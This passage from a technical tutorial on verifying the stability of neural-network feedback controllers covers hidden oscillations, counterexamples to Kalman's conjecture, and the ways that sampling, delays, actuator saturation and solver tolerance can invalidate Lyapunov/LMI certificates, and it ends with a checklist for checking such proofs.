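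The loop can then repeat the six values 1.0808, 0.3683, −0.7125, −1.0808, −0.3683, 0.7125 forever. For example, 1.8 × 1.0808 − 0.81 × 0.7125 − 1 = 0.3683. All six values lie on flat parts of the staircase, so small deviations from the cycle do not change f and follow only the linear part, which is stable. Near zero, the loop is $y_{k+1} = 0.3y_k - 0.81y_{k-1}$, whose eigenvalues have size 0.9, so it is stable there too. Both the oscillation and the equilibrium therefore attract nearby trajectories.

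A linear gain can sustain an oscillation only if the linear part shifts its phase by exactly 180 degrees. Seiler and Carrasco prove that a non-decreasing function can sustain a cycle of T steps if the shift is within 180/T degrees of 180. With a slope limit k, the same condition applies to G(z) + 1/k. For T = 6, a shift within 30 degrees of 180 is enough, and this loop reaches that range at k ≈ 1.3575. If f need not be odd, Zames–Falb multipliers prove stability up to k = 1.3028317, and a cycle of seven steps exists from k = 1.3028373. For this loop, a failed Zames–Falb test just above the second value is therefore correct, although every linear gain up to 3.61 is stable. The two limits are not always this close, as Kharitenko's example showed.

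Ordinary tanh can cause the same problem. Kuznetsov and Leonov, in *Hidden oscillations*, give the continuous-time system

$$\begin{aligned} x_1' &= -x_2 - 10\varphi(\sigma), & x_3' &= x_4, \\ x_2' &= x_1 - 10.1\varphi(\sigma), & x_4' &= -x_3 - x_4 + \varphi(\sigma), \end{aligned} \qquad \sigma = x_1 - 10.1x_3 - 0.1x_4.$$

With φ(σ) = kσ, the characteristic polynomial is

$$s^4 + (1 + 10.1k)s^3 + (2 + 10k)s^2 + s + 1,$$

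and all its roots have negative real parts for 0 < k < 9.90. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so Kalman's assumption holds with plenty of room. Yet with φ = tanh, simulations show a stable periodic oscillation alongside the stable equilibrium.

Kuznetsov and Leonov call such an oscillation hidden because no trajectory that starts close enough to an equilibrium leads to it, so simulations started there would miss it. To find it, they began with a function that is almost zero except near the origin, for which a theorem gives a periodic solution and a starting point. They then changed the function in small steps, first to saturation and then to tanh, starting each simulation where the previous one had ended. *Coexistence of hidden attractors and multistability in counterexamples to the Kalman conjecture* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2019) reports three hidden oscillations around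 a single stable equilibrium in another four-state system.

Simulated oscillations can be errors too. In 1966, Fitts published the first counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture, based on computer simulations in which one parameter ranged from 0.01 to 0.75. Barabanov showed in 1988 that the results for values between 0.572 and 0.75 were incorrect.

### Constructing an activation that breaks the loop

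When the solver fails, the dual LMI that the ReLU tests used to prove instability can point to a destabilizing activation. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2024) applies this to activations with slopes in [0, 1]. Its test uses a quadratic V and multipliers that compare neurons with the same activation at the same moment. The paper assumes that A is stable and that the feedthrough D has norm below 1.

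As with ReLU, the useful case is a dual solution H of rank one. Write $H = hh^\top$ and split h into a state part $h_1$ and a neuron part $h_2$. The dual constraints then imply two things. First,

$$Ah_1 + Bh_2 = 0,$$

so the loop is at rest in state $h_1$ if the neurons output $h_2$. Second, plot each neuron's input, an entry of $z = Ch_1 + Dh_2$, against its output in $h_2$, and add the origin. Every line between two of these points has a slope from 0 to 1. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines, and continuing horizontally at both ends, gives an activation f in the assumed class. With this f, the loop has a nonzero equilibrium at $h_1$, so it is not globally stable.

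In one example with two states and four neurons, $h_1$ = (0.7321, 1.5697). The neuron inputs are (−0.1277, −0.4363, 0.7985, 0.4179) and the outputs are (−0.0907, −0.1234, 0.0111, 0). A trajectory from (−0.5, −0.5) still converges to the origin, so a single simulation might not have revealed the problem.

Such a result proves that no test for this class can pass, but the network may still be stable with its actual activation. At the input 0.7985, the constructed function returns 0.0111, while tanh returns 0.66, so an engineer with a tanh network could look for constraints that exclude such flat functions.

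If H has rank above one, this method gives no answer. In the two-neuron loop at w = 4, the LMI has no solution, because ReLU belongs to the class and no quadratic V works for ReLU beyond w = 2√2. No non-decreasing activation gives this loop a second equilibrium, so H cannot have rank one. The loop is stable for every activation in the class, as the Lur'e–Postnikov function proves. The method also finds only equilibria, so showing that a loop fails by oscillating requires a construction like Seiler and Carrasco's.

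### A valid proof and an oscillating controller

In continuous time the two-neuron loop is globally stable for every w. For a controller that samples every h seconds, the stability limit from the Lur'e tests, $w^2 < (1+a)/(1-a)$ with $a = e^{-h}$, becomes a limit on the sampling interval:

$$1 - e^{-h} < \frac{2}{1 + w^2}.$$

At w = 10 the right side is 2/101, so h must stay below about 0.02 seconds. At h = 0.05, small disturbances grow by about 7 percent per sample, and the state eventually circles the origin once per second with an amplitude of about 1.7.

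Efimov and Aleksandrov study what discretization does to a Persidskii certificate. The explicit Euler method replaces $x' = F(x)$ with

$$x^+ = x + hF(x).$$

If the functions are locally Lipschitz and the LMI holds with a strictly positive $\Xi_0$, the part of the decay that is quadratic in the state, then every bounded set of the form V < H has a step size $h_0$ below which all trajectories starting in the set converge. This theorem does not give a value for $h_0$, which may shrink as the set grows.

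For the two-neuron loop, explicit Euler gives $(1-h)x + hW\tanh(x)$, which is the sampled loop with $h$ in place of $1 - e^{-h}$. If the loop is written with $x - \tanh(x)$ as a second function, the theorem applies for every $w$ and guarantees stability for fast enough sampling. The local calculation shows that $h_0$ cannot exceed $2/(1 + w^2)$.

The implicit Euler method evaluates F at the next state:

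$$x^+ = x + hF(x^+).$$

If no activation ever decreases, V is convex, and therefore

$$V(x^+) - V(x) \le \nabla V(x^+)^\top(x^+ - x) = h\,\nabla V(x^+)^\top F(x^+).$$

The right side is negative at every nonzero state for any step size $h$. The only limit on $h$ is that the equation for $x^+$ must have a solution. Efimov and Aleksandrov prove that one exists for small enough steps on any bounded set. For the two-neuron loop a solution always exists, so implicit Euler converges for every $w$ and every $h$.

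Simulation software often uses implicit methods, which compute the command from the plant's next state. A controller that holds its command between samples cannot do this, because it must choose the command before the plant reaches that state. With 0.05-second steps, an implicit simulation of the w = 10 loop converges, but a controller that samples every 0.05 seconds makes the loop oscillate. The simulation should hold the command between samples as the hardware does, and the proof should use the discrete-time LMI.

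### Other differences between the proof and the loop

A pure delay has a similar effect. If the two-neuron controller acts on the state from τ seconds earlier, the equilibrium loses stability at

$$\tau = \frac{\arctan(1/\omega)}{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{w^2 - 1},$$

which is about 0.010 seconds at w = 10. Sensors, filters and the network's own computing time can easily add up to that.

Actuator limits can destroy global stability even when the plant is stable without control. In Kuznetsov and Leonov's system, the linear feedback φ(σ) = σ gives a globally stable loop, and a linear Lyapunov test would correctly certify it. If the actuator clips its command at ±1, φ becomes the saturation function and a hidden oscillation appears. The loop would still settle after a small disturbance, but a large one could start an oscillation that never stops. *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems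 with saturated inputs* (2017) deals with the same problem in flight control. The remedy is to include the saturation in the LMI as one more function in the sector [0, 1].

The certified equilibrium may also be the wrong one. The three-neuron ReLU controller from the opening section brings every trajectory to x = 1. If the target is 0, the proof is still correct, but the loop never reaches the target. Raising the controller's last bias from 4 to 5 moves the equilibrium to 4/3. A certificate based on slope bounds remains valid after such a change, but a regional one does not.

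Replacing the activation after the proof may take the network outside the certified class. With tanh as f, the loop $x' = -x + 0.95f(x) + c$ has one globally stable equilibrium for every constant c. With SiLU and c = 0.31, it has three equilibria, near 1.04, 2.4 and 5.9, and the middle one is unstable. Replacing tanh with a coarse lookup table also changes the activation. If the table rounds tanh(0.05) up to 0.1, the output is twice the input, which is outside the sector [0, 1].

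A certificate can also establish less than its reader assumes. *The birth of the global stability theory* includes an example from Barbashin and Krasovsky's 1952 paper:

$$x_1' = -\frac{2x_1}{(1+x_1^2)^2} + 2x_2, \qquad x_2' = -\frac{2x_1 + 2x_2}{(1+x_1^2)^2}, \qquad V = x_2^2 + \frac{x_1^2}{1+x_1^2}.$$

V is positive and decreases everywhere except at the origin. But on the trajectory that starts at (10, 1), $x_1$ grows by about 2 per unit of time forever, while V falls only from 1.9901 to about 1.9895. V levels off as $x_1$ grows, so it fails the growth condition.

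### Checking the solver's answer

Solvers work in rounded arithmetic and stop once the constraints hold to within a tolerance, often around 10⁻⁸. Take the loop $x' = -x + bf(x)$ with f in the sector [0, 1] and b = 1 + 10⁻⁹. With P = 1 and the multiplier λ = 1, the matrix in the LMI is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & b + 1 \\ b + 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix being tested is 10⁻⁹, which is positive but within the solver's tolerance, so the solver may accept the matrix. Yet f(s) = s gives $x' = 10^{-9}x$, whose nonzero solutions diverge.

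Setting P and all multipliers to zero also gives a false solution, because it satisfies any of these LMIs if the inequality need not be strict. The sampled check of ControlSynth had this flaw. A check avoids both problems if it requires P − I to be positive semidefinite and the largest eigenvalue of the LMI's matrix to be below some −ε, with ε well above the tolerance.

A solution with such a margin allows an exact check. Round P and the multipliers to short fractions, then rebuild the LMI's matrix M from the plant and the stored weights, which are exact binary fractions. Choose a number c below the margin and compute an approximate Cholesky factor L, a triangular matrix for which $LL^\top$ is close to −M − cI. Then calculate the remainder in exact arithmetic:

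$$R = -M - cI - LL^\top.$$

If the absolute values in each row of R add up to less than c, M is negative definite, because the eigenvalues of R are then smaller than c in absolute value and $LL^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, however inaccurate L is. P can be checked the same way. Kharitenko's certificate in exact fractions serves the same purpose. Sampled models contain matrix exponentials, whose entries are generally not fractions, so for these models c must also cover the error from rounding them.

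For the two-neuron loop at w = 10, take P = I, with every integral weight and every sector multiplier equal to 100. The matrix splits into two blocks,

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & \pm 10 \\ \pm 10 & -200 \end{pmatrix},$$

each with determinant 300 and negative diagonal entries. Whole-number arithmetic is enough to complete this proof.

### Before accepting a certificate

1. Compare the certified equations with the hardware and software. Look for missing delays, filters and actuator limits.
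2. If the proof is in continuous time, ask for a discrete-time one at the actual sampling rate.
3. Find out which equilibrium the proof covers, whether it is the intended one, and which changes in bias, reference or steady disturbance it allows.
4. Ask which starting states the proof covers. For a global claim, check that V grows in every direction. For a regional one, compare the region with the disturbances expected in operation.
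5. Write down the assumed class of activations and check that the deployed function belongs to it, including any rounding or lookup table.
6. Ask how much error in the plant model the proof tolerates.
7. Obtain P and the multipliers, and verify them exactly with code that does not share the solver's setup.
8. Repeat the test after any change to the weights, including pruning, rounding and further training.
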